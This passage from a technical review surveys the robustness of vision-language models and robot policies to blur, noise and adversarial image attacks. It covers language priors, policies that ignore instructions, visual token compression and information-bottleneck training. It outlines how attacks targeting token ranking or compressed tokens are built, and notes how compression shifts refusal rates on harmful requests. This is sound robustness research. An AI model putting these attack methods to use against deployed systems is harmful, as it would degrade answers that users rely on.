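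For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22, and the model follows a clear image 73% of the time. A 4-pixel blur sets τ to 1/17, which subtracts 0.31 × 2.83 = 0.88 from the log-odds and lowers the rate to about 53%. If the prior is also 2 units stronger than average, the rate falls to about 42%.

Both weights were clearly above zero in ten of the eleven models; in Gemma-3, the weight of the prior was too uncertain to tell. In the models where the researchers controlled the blur at the input size, the strongest blur lowered the image's win rate by 20 to 48 points, whether the prior was weak or strong. But the two factors explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between individual cases, so the formula describes a tendency and predicts single answers poorly.

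Three of the models shrink every image to 336 or 224 pixels, and their measured sensitivity to blur depended heavily on whether the researchers blurred the image before or after this step. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size files, the estimated weight of clarity in these models was close to zero (0.06, 0.07 and −0.01). When they applied the same blur after the shrinking, the weights rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. A tester who blurred only the original files would have called all three models robust to blur, because the shrinking had already removed most of it.

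The object that contradicted the prior was the decisive part of the picture. Blurring only that object lowered the model's preference for the picture's answer by 0.59 to 1.91 logits. Turning a region of the same size elsewhere grey shifted it by at most 0.13, though grey is a milder change than blur. The clearest comparison started from heavily blurred images. Restoring only the object raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 points in all nine models tested, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little. On images that were already clear, sharpening the object or raising its contrast didn't help.

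Three closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, depended on clarity in the same way. They gave the picture's answer in 83% to 91% of cases when shown only a crop around the object, and in 30% to 51% when shown a random crop of the same size.

To trace the evidence inside the open models, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on the original image and replaced some of its internal features with those from a grey copy. They did this in one group of layers at a time, either at the visual tokens or at the answer position, the token from which the model produces its reply. If the replacement weakens the preference for "eagle" as much as a grey picture would, the evidence was passing through those layers at that position.

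In early layers the evidence was at the visual tokens, and in late layers it was at the answer position. The experiment located this shift between 53% and 74% of the way through the network in all eleven models. Some shift is inevitable, since the answer has to come out at the end. A small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions, then writes the evidence into the answer. In seven of the eight types of architecture, disabling the 20 most important heads reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Amplifying those heads threefold recovered the image's answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where the model had followed its prior.

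The evidence took the same route when the picture agreed with the prior. The model therefore probably uses the same fallback on ordinary photographs, where nobody notices because it usually gives the right answer.

Suppose a benchmark has 95 photographs of yellow bananas and 5 of green ones. A model correctly answers "yellow" for all 95 yellow bananas, whether the photographs are clear or blurred. On the green ones, blur lowers its accuracy from 73% to 53%, as in the example above. Its overall accuracy falls by only one point, from about 98.7% to 97.7%, so the model appears almost unaffected by blur. In a shop where half the bananas are green, the same blur would lower its overall accuracy by 10 points. The wrong answers would be as fluent as the right ones, so a customer would have no sign that the model had ignored the picture.

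NaturalBench pairs each yes-or-no question with two ordinary photographs that have opposite answers, so the answer a model would give from the text alone is right for one photograph and wrong for the other. LLaVA-NeXT was right 72% of the time when its text-only answer was correct for the photograph, and 43% of the time when it wasn't. The gap was 22 and 37 points for two related models. The prior here is mostly a bias toward "yes" or "no" and reflects little knowledge of the world.

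On these photographs, turning the contradicting object grey had about as much effect as turning everything else grey. The finding that this object is decisive is therefore well supported for images composed around a single surprise, but less so for everyday scenes. Vankadaru and DuTell had written down 19 predictions in advance. Two held for every model, seven failed, and most of the rest gave mixed results.

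### Robot policies that overlook the instruction

Models can neglect text as well as images. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, damaging the wording generally hurt performance more than damaging the picture, as one would expect of models that rely heavily on the question. Some robot controllers show the reverse. A vision-language-action model, or policy, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and outputs the movements of a robot arm.

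Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. On average, moving the camera lowered the success rate by about 62 points, changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by about 60, and rewording the instruction lowered it by 25. One of the better policies, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 81.5% under rewording. Fei and colleagues call this "barely affected", which understates a drop of nearly 16 points, but the drop was small enough to make them suspicious.

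They considered three explanations: the policy might understand the new wording, it might match a few keywords to a known task, or it might make little use of the instruction and infer the task from the scene. They thought keyword matching unlikely because some of the rewordings replaced object names with descriptions, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate.

To test whether the policy understood its instructions or ignored them, Fei and colleagues first gave it an empty instruction. A policy that depended on language should have failed. On the Object suite, where the tasks involve picking up different groceries, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before. They report a significant drop only on the Long suite, whose tasks consist of several steps.

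They then changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings showed the policy still carrying out the original task. For example, when told to pick up the butter, it picked up the alphabet soup. The policy had been stable under rewording largely because it did not use the instruction.

The evidence shows at most that OpenVLA-OFT largely ignores the instruction, not that it ignores it completely. With reworded instructions, it succeeded on 99.0% of the Object tasks in the final benchmark but on only 53.2% of the Goal tasks. The Goal tasks all share one scene, so the policy can't work out from the scene which task to carry out. Rewording the instruction could not hurt a policy that never used it. Given this result, it is hard to explain why an empty instruction would do serious damage only on the Long suite. The policy probably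 learned to ignore the instruction wherever it could identify the task from the scene.

Some of the stability in the same study is more benign. Several policies lost only about 10 points when the lighting changed. To find out why, the researchers replaced all camera images with black frames, and success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the external camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts by using a second camera on the robot's wrist. Lighting changes mostly affect the external view, so these policies held up partly because the wrist camera still showed them the objects. When the instruction is empty, the policy has no other input from which to learn what the user wants.

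Two newer policies, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, do respond to language, but selectively. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested them in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* on 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations. They altered the instruction by substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming an object absent from the scene, or deleting the text. For each altered instruction, they restored the original internal features in one layer of the module that generates the movements, and measured how the error relative to the demonstrated movement changed. A large change means that the layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement.

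Both policies reacted strongly to an empty instruction and most strongly to reversed directions. Synonyms and general terms had less effect. Surprisingly, replacing a noun with the name of an absent object also had less effect, and in GR00T the effect was almost the same as that of a synonym.

This fits the earlier finding better than it first appears to, because a noun often repeats what the scene already shows, while "left" may settle a choice that the scene leaves open. Wulff and Cangelosi didn't test that explanation. They compared each movement with the original demonstration, so their measurements show that the language influences the movement, but not that the robot would follow the new instruction. The evidence is also much firmer for GR00T than for π0.5, because for most layers they used a faster approximation of the procedure. It tracked the exact version closely in GR00T (a correlation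 of 0.95) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.09), where the two versions disagreed about the sign of the effect for reversed directions.

How sensitive a policy appears also depends on how its instructions are reworded. In *RobustVLA*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) also tested π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on LIBERO. Its success rate fell from 96.0% to 78.7% when they changed individual words, to 84.7% when they changed sentence structure, and to 79.2% with ambiguous or distracting instructions. In Fei and colleagues' tests, π0 fell from 94.2% to 61.0%. The same policy can lose 11 points or 33, depending on the paraphrases. Neither result suggests that π0 ignores its instructions altogether.

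Guo and colleagues then trained the policy to produce the same movements regardless of wording. Its success rate after changes to individual words rose from 78.7% to 91.3%. A policy could meet that training goal by learning what the paraphrases mean or by relying less on the text, and the success rate would rise either way.

Another experiment used a real robot arm that took spoken commands through a speech recogniser. The speech included dialect, unusual word order and irrelevant remarks. The recogniser is another bottleneck, since the policy receives only the text it produces. Recognition errors led the unprotected policies to misread commands, for instance about where to place a cup. These failures also suggest that the policies were using the words.

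### When a prior is legitimate evidence

There is a fair objection to treating all of this as a fault. A person looking through fog at a yellow-or-green banana would also guess "yellow", and would usually be right. Bayes' rule says how far that guess can go:

odds of yellow, given the picture = prior odds of yellow × P(picture | yellow) / P(picture | green)

If 95% of bananas are yellow, the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favor of yellow. Suppose a green banana is three times as likely as a yellow one to produce a certain blurred picture. The odds become 19 to 3, so "yellow" is still the better answer, with a probability of 86%. For a clear picture, the ratio might be a thousand instead of three. The odds would then be 19 to 1,000, and the answer should be "green", with a probability of 98%. A good observer therefore relies more on the prior as the picture gets worse. Vankadaru and DuTell's formula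 also adds the contributions of the picture and the prior in log-odds. They compare it with the way people combine several senses, giving more weight to the more reliable ones, but they didn't test whether the models' weights are right.

The defence holds only if the prior matches the setting where the model is used. In the shop where half the bananas are green, the prior odds are 1 to 1, and the blurred picture makes green the better answer by 3 to 1. A model that still uses prior odds of 19 to 1 for yellow, learned elsewhere, will answer "yellow" and be wrong on three out of four such pictures. Similarly, a robot can reasonably infer its task from the scene if each scene always comes with the same task. A simulator can be set up that way, but in a real kitchen the same scene can come with different tasks.

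The prior must also give way when the picture is clear. A plainly visible eagle, for example, should outweigh almost any prior that favors a parrot. The models in *Believing Is Seeing* failed this test on 18% to 36% of the undamaged images, depending on the model. WHOOPS consists of unusual images, so these rates don't show how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

For some tasks, the typical answer is unacceptable, however accurate it is on average. Someone who has a scan checked for abnormalities already knows that most scans are normal, so a model that reports "normal" whenever the image is poor adds nothing in the cases that matter. The model should at least express its uncertainty, as Gemma did when it answered "unknown" under heavy noise, even though the benchmark marked that answer wrong. Vankadaru and DuTell point out that an operator can measure the strength of the prior in advance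 by asking the question without the image. The system could then flag queries with a strong prior and a poor image so that a person can look at the image.

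## Does passing fewer visual tokens make a model more robust or less?

Passing fewer visual tokens usually makes a model less robust. A vision-language model that keeps only a small share of its visual tokens tends to answer fewer questions correctly on perturbed images than it would with all of them. The gap between its clean and perturbed accuracy can still shrink, partly because its clean accuracy falls too, and partly because a standard attack also perturbs tokens that the language model never receives.

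Passing fewer visual tokens could plausibly make a model more robust, but only if the dropped tokens are irrelevant, misleading or more damaged than the ones that stay. Most of a photograph is background, and speckle damages the background as much as the fruit, so dropping the background tokens also removes their noise. But the remaining tokens are as noisy as before, and there are fewer of them. If every token carried an independent noisy reading of the same colour, averaging 64 readings instead of 576 would make the error √(576/64) = 3 times as large. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how the model chooses which tokens to keep.

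### How a model chooses which tokens to keep

Token compression can save a lot of computation because the compute needed for attention in the language model grows with the square of the number of tokens. Most methods score every visual token and keep the top K. Some then merge the rest into a few extra tokens or into the kept ones.

The score often comes from attention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, write it as

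s_j = (1/|R|) · Σ_{i∈R} a_ij

where a_ij is the attention that text token i pays to visual token j, and R is a chosen set of text tokens, sometimes only the last one. If the model keeps a fifth of 576 tokens, the 116 with the highest scores go on to the next layer. FastV, an early method of this type, makes the cut once, near the start of the language model. Other methods, such as VisionZip, use attention inside the vision encoder and make the cut before the language model runs, so their choice doesn't depend on the question.

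Passing fewer visual tokens often lowers scores only slightly on clean images. *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (Song, Ham and colleagues, 2026) compares token-selection methods on LLaVA-1.5 across nine benchmarks. The paper's own method kept 99.3% of the full-token score with 128 tokens and 95.0% with 32. FastV kept only 72.4% with 64.

The effect of dropping tokens varies by task, which the averages don't show. On POPE's questions about objects, one method scored 87.9 with 32 tokens, against 85.9 for the full model. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in photographs, the same method fell from 58.2 to 53.2. Dropping tokens may therefore remove some distractions, but it also removes small text.

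There is also no single set of "important" tokens. Song and colleagues compared a method that keeps the most attended tokens with one that keeps a varied selection. When each kept 64 tokens, the overlap between the selections (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either) was between 0.18 and 0.26, compared with about 0.06 for two random selections. Accuracy was similar on most tests, but when they compared two versions of their own method that differed in the same way, one was right and the other wrong on 13.4% of GQA questions.

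### Random noise changes the selection

Suppose a model keeps only the 64 highest-scoring visual tokens, and the token with the brand on the fruit sticker ranks 60th. Speckle slightly raises the scores of ten background patches, and the sticker's token falls to 70th. The model then drops it, so a small change in scores removes the whole token from the language model's input. The same change would hardly matter in a full-token model, because later layers could still attend to the token.

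Zhang and colleagues tested this on POPE with LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. They added random noise of up to 16 or 32 steps on the 0–255 colour scale to the images, and dropped visual tokens at the language model's second layer, keeping anywhere from all of them to a tenth. The gap between accuracy on clean and noisy images widened as they kept fewer tokens.

They then tested whether noise lowers accuracy by changing which tokens the model keeps or by spoiling the content of those tokens. They gave the model the noisy image but made it keep the tokens that it would have chosen for the clean one, and accuracy returned close to its clean level. The noisy tokens still contained most of what the model needed, so the unstable choice of tokens caused most of the loss. A deployed system can't use this repair because it has no clean copy to rank, but the experiment is convincing as a diagnosis.

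The pattern is less general than the POPE curves suggest. The paper also gives accuracies under random noise for other tests and another model, LLaVA-NeXT. The table below shows the accuracy drops calculated from them, in percentage points, first with all tokens and then with FastV keeping 20%.

| Model | POPE | TextVQA | MME (general perception) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 2.3 → 9.3 | 13.4 → 11.0 | 2.3 → 6.8 |
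| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.5 → 7.1 | 6.2 → 8.4 | 1.9 → 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 2.9 → 6.8 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 1.3 → 1.1 |

Compression made the drop larger in six of the nine cases and smaller in three. The smaller drops don't show a benefit, because accuracy on the noisy images was lower with compression in all nine cases. On TextVQA, compression had already lowered clean accuracy from 88.2% to 74.3% for LLaVA and from 91.4% to 66.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, so there was less accuracy left to lose. SparseVLM, a different method that merges some of the discarded tokens, made the drop smaller in most cases, again from a lower clean accuracy.

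Song and colleagues found the same instability independently. Adding mild noise, changing the padding colour or slightly resizing the image changed how LLaVA's tokens ranked by attention. Patches showing players and a ball stayed near the top, while uninformative patches moved around and sometimes briefly ranked high. The researchers measured each token's instability as the standard deviation of its attention across the altered copies, divided by the mean. Among tokens with similar average attention, removing the unstable ones reduced accuracy less than removing the stable ones. The ranking is therefore least reliable for unimportant patches, and this does harm when one of them takes a useful patch's place.

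### Failures that an ordinary attack doesn't find

*Less Is More* also introduces a measure of how much worse a perturbation is for the compressed model. The compression sensitivity gap is the relative robustness with all tokens minus the relative robustness with compression:

gap = A_full(perturbed) / A_full(clean) − A_comp(perturbed) / A_comp(clean)

For LLaVA on POPE under random noise, the gap is 0.977 − 0.895, or about 8 percentage points. Across the paper's tests, the average gap was 2.36% under random noise and 47.61% under the paper's own attack, which targets the ranking. The introduction attributes the 2.36% to "baseline attacks", but the detailed results report it for random noise alone.

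Ordinary adversarial attacks often produced a negative gap, which makes compression look protective. One such attack, computed on the uncompressed LLaVA, cut that model's TextVQA accuracy to 13.1%. The compressed model scored 19.6% on the same images, although it had been less accurate than the uncompressed model on clean images.

Under the ranking attack, by contrast, LLaVA was less robust when it kept fewer tokens. The attack alters only the regions that the model had ranked lowest, making them rank above the useful ones. On POPE, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 92.0% with all tokens, from 95.2% to 60.5% with half of them, and from 88.4% to 36.3% with 20%. Measurements inside the full-token model suggest a reason. The altered patches rank high for a few layers, and then attention returns to the informative ones. It can't do so after compression, because the informative patches have been discarded.

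These figures assume the attacker knows the model and its compression settings. A version of the attack for unknown models still produced an average gap of 29.97%, but it needs an added border that covers about 30% of the patches, which is much more conspicuous than faint noise.

### The attack and the model use different tokens

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression*, examine how much standard tests overestimate a compressed model's robustness. Many evaluators attack only the vision encoder, which takes less computation than attacking the whole system and doesn't require access to the language model. The usual attack looks for a small change to the image that moves all 576 of the encoder's output vectors away from their clean values. A compressed model may use only 16 of them, so about 97% of the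 vectors the attack tries to change never reach the language model.

To measure the effect of this mismatch, the researchers restricted the attack to the top-ranked tokens and varied their number. They used LLaVA with VisionZip and a perturbation budget of 2/255. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Tokens attacked | Model keeps 192 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 16 |
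|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 55.7% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Top 192 | 50.7% | 48.8% | 45.3% |
| Top 64 | 53.2% | 48.7% | 44.7% |
| Top 16 | 60.4% | 56.0% | 44.4% |

In each column, the attack that matches the model does the most damage. The full-token attack leaves the 16-token model with an accuracy of 49.7%, while the matched attack leaves it with 44.4%, so the usual test overstates robust accuracy by at least 5 points. Mismatch in the other direction is worse, with an attack on the top 16 tokens leaving the 192-token model at 60.4% because it misses most of the tokens that model uses. Smaller differences in the table mean little, because the main experiments use 1,000 questions per test set, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 points for a single accuracy near 50%.

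Here the attack's gradients are accurate, but they are computed on a model that nobody has deployed. This problem differs from gradient masking, which a later section covers.

The researchers ranked LLaVA's tokens by attention on attacked images and measured how far each had moved from its clean value. The average movement was largest among the few highest-ranked tokens and fell as lower-ranked ones were included. Compression keeps the highest-ranked tokens, so it retains the most distorted ones and discards cleaner ones. The paper calls this a "distortion concentrator". Because the ranking came from the attacked images, some tokens may have ranked high because the attack had distorted them, but the language model still receives the most distorted tokens.

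An evaluator usually doesn't know how many tokens the deployed system keeps. The CAGE attack therefore weights each token by its chance of surviving across a range of possible settings, and also tries to make the system keep the most distorted tokens. The table below shows average results for five compression methods on LLaVA. The 576-token rows have no compression.

| Test set | Tokens | Clean | Full-token attack | CAGE | No image |
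|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 (everyday photographs) | 576 | 74.5% | 55.8% | 49.4% | 44.3% |
| | 64 | 69.8% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| | 16 | 61.6% | 50.3% | 42.9% | 44.3% |
| GQA (relations between objects) | 576 | 60.3% | 42.3% | 39.4% | 21.7% |
| | 64 | 52.6% | 40.2% | 34.9% | 21.7% |
| | 16 | 46.2% | 38.7% | 33.1% | 21.7% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 576 | 57.5% | 34.7% | 26.5% | 10.3% |
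| | 64 | 53.4% | 31.1% | 18.9% | 10.3% |
| | 16 | 40.1% | 25.5% | 15.7% | 10.3% |

Under the full-token attack, the compressed model gets more of the attacked images wrong on all three test sets. Its relative robustness still rises, but only because its clean accuracy falls faster than its robust accuracy. On VQA-v2, cutting the visual tokens to 16 shrinks the accuracy drop from 18.7 points to 11.3 and raises relative robustness from 0.75 to 0.82.

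The blind scores in the last column explain part of this. LLaVA answers 44.3% of the VQA-v2 questions correctly without any image, and compression can't reduce that score. If we subtract it from each model's accuracy, the full-token model keeps 38% of the remainder under attack, and the 16-token model keeps 35%. On TextVQA, they keep 52% and 51%. The apparent gain in robustness disappears on both test sets. It remains on GQA, where they keep 53% and 69%, so the language prior isn't the whole explanation.

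CAGE removes most of what is left. On GQA, the model keeps about the same share of its advantage with 576 tokens (46%) as with 16 (47%). On TextVQA, the share falls from 34% with 576 tokens to 18% with 16. On VQA-v2, the 16-token model does no better on attacked images than it would without seeing them. Relative robustness can still rise at the smallest settings because clean accuracy keeps dropping, while accuracy under attack is already close to the blind score and has little room to fall.

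But CAGE is also the stronger attack without compression. On VQA-v2, it beats the full-token attack by 6.4 points with all 576 tokens and by 9.0 points with 64. On all three test sets, more than half of its advantage at 64 tokens is already there without compression, and compression adds a modest 2 to 4 points.

The wording of the paper's claim became weaker, which fits these numbers. The first preprint's abstract says that existing attacks "can substantially overestimate the robustness" of compressed models, while the abstract on the conference's website says only that they "cannot fully disclose" the vulnerabilities. The conference abstract still says that assessments which ignore compression can be too optimistic, and the lay summary still says that compression can make models look more robust than they are.

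The mismatch also depends on where the compression happens. Qwen2.5-VL merges its patches before it produces visual tokens, so an attack on those tokens already takes the merging into account. With all 144 of the model's tokens, CAGE and the full-token attack left almost the same accuracy on VQA-v2 (40.2% and 40.3%). When further compression cut the tokens to 72, the averages were 32.3% under CAGE and 36.9% under the full-token attack.

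### Images that fail only after compression

Average accuracy can't show whether compression caused a particular failure, because the model might have failed on the same image even with all its visual tokens. Two studies from September 2026 therefore run each attacked image through the model twice, with and without compression.

*Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures failures specific to compression. It starts with questions that the model answers correctly on the clean image, both with all visual tokens and after compression. It counts a failure when the answer on the attacked image is still right with all tokens but wrong after compression. The attack uses only the vision encoder and reuses one altered image for every compression method and setting. On LLaVA-1.5, the failure rate averaged 20.35% across three test sets, four methods and four token budgets,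 rising from 12.04% with 192 tokens to 28.78% with 32. With all tokens, the same images made the model fail on only 6.92% of the questions it had answered correctly before the attack.

By this measure CAGE causes few failures, 5.92% on average. But it also breaks about half of the full-token answers, and a question that fails both with and without compression doesn't count as compression-specific, so the low rate doesn't mean the attack is weak.

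Li and colleagues also tested whether the choice of tokens causes these failures. They took attacked images that the model got wrong only after compression, and swapped some of the kept tokens for the same number of discarded ones, leaving the encoder's features unchanged. Swapping 7.5% of the tokens at random corrected 17.4% of the answers. Choosing the swaps using the right answer corrected 42.0%. A real system wouldn't have that information, but the result shows that for many of these images, evidence for the right answer survived the attack and compression then discarded it. The success of random swaps suggests that many of the wrong answers were close calls.

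A defence that makes token selection more stable further supports this explanation. The researchers ranked the tokens on four copies of the image, shifted by up to 7 pixels, and kept those with the best average rank. With VisionZip, the failure rate fell from 18.22% to 3.39%. When they redesigned the attack to account for the shifted copies, the rate rose to 12.70%, so the defence still helped, but much less.

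The other study reduces the influence of the language prior. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, kept only questions that LLaVA answered correctly with the picture and incorrectly with a black one. Their altered images left 96.3% of the full-token accuracy intact. Of the questions that the model still answered correctly with all tokens, and had also answered correctly on the clean image after compression, 22.1% failed once the altered image was compressed. The gap between clean and attacked accuracy widened steadily:

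| Tokens kept | 576 | 192 | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop (points) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 15.6 |

This is the opposite of the result on VQA-v2, where the drops under the full-token attack shrank. Fewer questions here have an answer that the model can fall back on, and the attack barely lowers full-token accuracy, so accuracy still has plenty of room to fall. The compression is also slightly artificial, because Yan and colleagues refill all 576 positions with copies of the kept vectors. Their language model therefore receives a longer sequence of tokens than a deployed one would.

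One result from the same study supports the filtering argument. The researchers ran the attack from *Less Is More*, which targets token selection inside the language model, against methods that select tokens before the language model. On TextVQA, accuracy under attack was 77.4% with all tokens and averaged 81.5% across these methods with 192 tokens. Compression seems to have removed some of the disturbance, though the average didn't rise on the other three test sets. An attack aimed at one selection rule may have little effect on another, so withstanding this attack is only limited evidence that a compressed model is robust.

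### When dropping tokens helps

The clearest evidence for compression concerns robustness in a different sense. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refuse harmful requests that come with an image, and how often they describe things that aren't there. They propose that some visual tokens fit poorly with the language model's text features and disturb its behaviour. At a chosen middle layer, they remove the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the second half of the text.

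This raised Qwen2.5-VL's average refusal rate across three collections of harmful requests from 20.4% to 33.7%. Accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of false visual claims, rose by 0.75 points. Removing the best-aligned tokens instead made the refusal rate fall sharply.

Ordinary compression had no consistent effect. FastV reduced Qwen2.5-VL's refusals from 19.0% to zero on one collection and raised them from 8.5% to 29.8% on another. Gu and colleagues chose the layer and the share of tokens by searching on validation data, so their main results are close to the best case. But they report that a fixed layer also works well.

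These findings don't conflict with the studies of noise and attacks, because a refusal rate doesn't measure whether a model can still tell the colour of a banana under speckle noise. In both cases, removing the same number of tokens can help or harm, depending on which ones are removed.

### Connectors that compress by design

Some models, such as InstructBLIP, are built to pass on few visual tokens. InstructBLIP's Q-Former turns the whole image into 32. These models don't drop tokens at random or by a ranking that noise could change, so we might expect them to avoid the problem.

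Zhang and colleagues (2025) found compressed connectors more vulnerable to attack. They compared InstructBLIP with LLaVA, which has an MLP connector, on 2,000 questions from VQA-v2. One attack tried to change the encoder's output as much as possible and the other the connector's output, each with a perturbation budget of 8/255. To test whether the number of tokens was responsible, they also averaged LLaVA's tokens in square blocks, cutting them from 576 to 144 and then to 36. The figures are scores on the benchmark's 100-point scale.

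| Model | Tokens | Clean | Attack on encoder output | Attack on connector output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576 | 77.3 | 69.3 | 71.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged | 144 | 76.0 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged | 36 | 73.1 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 32 | 75.5 | 44.9 | 41.5 |
| InstructBLIP-XXL | 32 | 71.9 | 43.6 | 31.0 |

LLaVA with 36 tokens has nearly as few as InstructBLIP, but it scores more than 20 points higher under either attack. Having few tokens is therefore not enough to make a model fragile. Zhang and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's fragility to the design of its Q-Former.

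The table only partly supports that conclusion. The two families use different vision encoders, and attacking the encoder's output alone lowers InstructBLIP's scores by about 30 points and LLaVA's by about 8, so much of the difference may come from the encoders. Comparing the two attacks on the same model is fairer. Attacking the connector lowers LLaVA's scores no further, but lowers those of the four InstructBLIP models by another 3 to 13 points. With a second attack method, which penalises the total size of the change instead of capping each pixel, InstructBLIP-XXL's score fell from 41.5 to 11.5. This extra damage does seem to depend on the Q-Former.

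It is another case of mismatch between the attack and the model. An evaluator who attacked only the encoder would credit InstructBLIP-XXL with 41.5 points, when a better-targeted attack leaves 11.5. But the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model for the full effect. Under an attack through a separately trained substitute Q-Former, the four InstructBLIP models averaged 40.4, only about 3 points lower than under the encoder attack.

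In the corruption experiments by Chandhok and colleagues, by contrast, the Q-Former's output was steadier than that of LLaVA's MLP. The results may differ because an attack is aimed at the Q-Former, while noise and blur are not. Each query mixes many patches, so changes in unrelated directions largely cancel, but an attack can shift the patches so that the changes add up. An attack may also be able to change the weights of the mixture, because they depend on the patches' content. Block averaging has fixed weights, which would explain why LLaVA's averaged tokens show no such weakness. Neither study tested this explanation.

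These results may conflict less than they seem to. Most of the difference under both corruption and attack is already present at the encoder, so both comparisons could largely reflect an encoder that is robust to noise but vulnerable to attacks. Training a Q-Former and an MLP on the same encoder, then running both kinds of test on each, would separate the effect of the connector from that of the encoder.

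## Does training a model to compress its inputs make it robust?

Training a vision-language model to discard information has so far made it slightly better on corrupted inputs, but the main experiments didn't test whether it withstands a well-designed attack. Training the vision encoder on attacked images works better, raising accuracy under attack by a large margin, though the model loses some accuracy on clean images, especially when it has to read text.

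### What the information bottleneck rewards

The connectors and token-dropping methods described so far exist to save computation, and any change in robustness is a side effect. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, makes the loss of information a goal of training. For an input X, a correct answer Y and a representation Z, training minimises

β · I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y)

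The first term penalizes every bit of information Z holds about the input, useful or not, and the second rewards every bit it holds about the answer. β sets their relative weight. Storing the speckle on a photograph adds to the penalty without helping to predict the answer, so the best Z leaves it out.

By the same arithmetic, training can remove details that matter. Suppose fruit stickers show 16 equally common brands, so storing the brand takes 4 bits, and one training question in a hundred asks about it. If the model computes Z before the question arrives, storing the brand provides an average of 0.04 useful bits per question and adds a penalty of 4β. When β is above 0.01, dropping the brand improves the objective. The colour of a banana, which takes one bit to store and comes up in half the questions, is kept until β reaches 0.5.

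Mutual information is hard to compute in a large network, so Alemi and colleagues (2017) replaced both terms with quantities that a network can calculate. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, describe this variational version. Its loss is the average over the training examples of

−log q(y | z) + β · KL( p(z | x) ‖ r(z) )

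For each number in the representation, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the model draws the number at random from the bell curve they define, p(z | x). The first term is small when the answering part of the model, q, gives the correct answer a high probability. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much p(z | x) differs from a reference distribution r, usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is the same for every image.

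For one number with mean m and standard deviation s, the second term equals ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). The term is zero when the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, but then the number is pure noise. Coding yellow as a mean of 2 and green as a mean of −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, raises the term to about 2.3. Training therefore favors an encoder that keeps only information that improves the answers and fills the rest of the representation with noise.

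Compression might help because features that vary with the speckle but not with the answer should disappear, and a perturbation that shifts a mean by 0.1 makes little difference beside noise ten times as large. But the loss covers only the training images and doesn't limit how far a mean can move when an image changes slightly. An encoder that places a clean yellow banana at 2 and an almost identical attacked copy at −2 has the same training loss as one that places both at 2.

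Korshunova and colleagues built a small example in which the most compressed solution would also be the most robust. One feature ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the correct label. A second feature ranges from −1 to 1 and has the right sign only 90% of the time. A classifier needs only the sign of the first feature, and an attacker usually has to change that feature a lot to flip its sign. Yet the bottleneck classifier they trained also relied on the second feature, so an attack that shifted that feature by 1 lowered the classifier's accuracy. They don't know whether the cause was the training procedure, the approximations in the loss or the competition between the loss's two terms.

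### Bottlenecks in vision-language models

An early multimodal version is the Correlation Information Bottleneck, which Jiang, Liu and Zheng (2022), in *Correlation Information Bottleneck*, used to fine-tune nine pretrained models for visual question answering. They split the input into an image Xᵥ and a text Xₗ, with representations Tᵥ and Tₗ, and replaced the compression term with an upper bound:

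I(X; T) ≤ I(Xᵥ; Tᵥ) + I(Xₗ; Tₗ) − I(Tᵥ; Tₗ) + D

D measures how much the two representations differ as distributions. Because the third term has a minus sign, training rewards information that the image and text share. If the question mentions bananas, their presence in the picture is shared information but their colour is not, so training favours keeping the colour only if it helps predict the answer.

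Jiang and colleagues report better accuracy and robustness on five test sets with reworded questions, edited images or misleading shortcuts. One of the five, CV-VQA, partly tests whether a model ignores changes that should alter its answer. In each edited image, one of the objects that the question asks the model to count has been removed, so the correct answer changes. But all five test sets are fixed collections, and none contains an attack computed against the trained model.

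*Visual Instruction Bottleneck Tuning* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a modern model, LLaVA-1.5. Its method, Vittle, inserts the bottleneck after layer 24 of the 32 layers in the language model. One small network produces the means and variances for the visual tokens, and another does so for the text. The later layers receive the average of the noisy sample and the original vector. The bottleneck is loose because the penalty applies only to the noisy sample, and the original vector still passes through at half weight.

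The paper also derives a limit on how much performance can degrade when the data shift. It uses the mutual-information measure of performance from the same group's earlier study of distribution shifts. In simplified notation:

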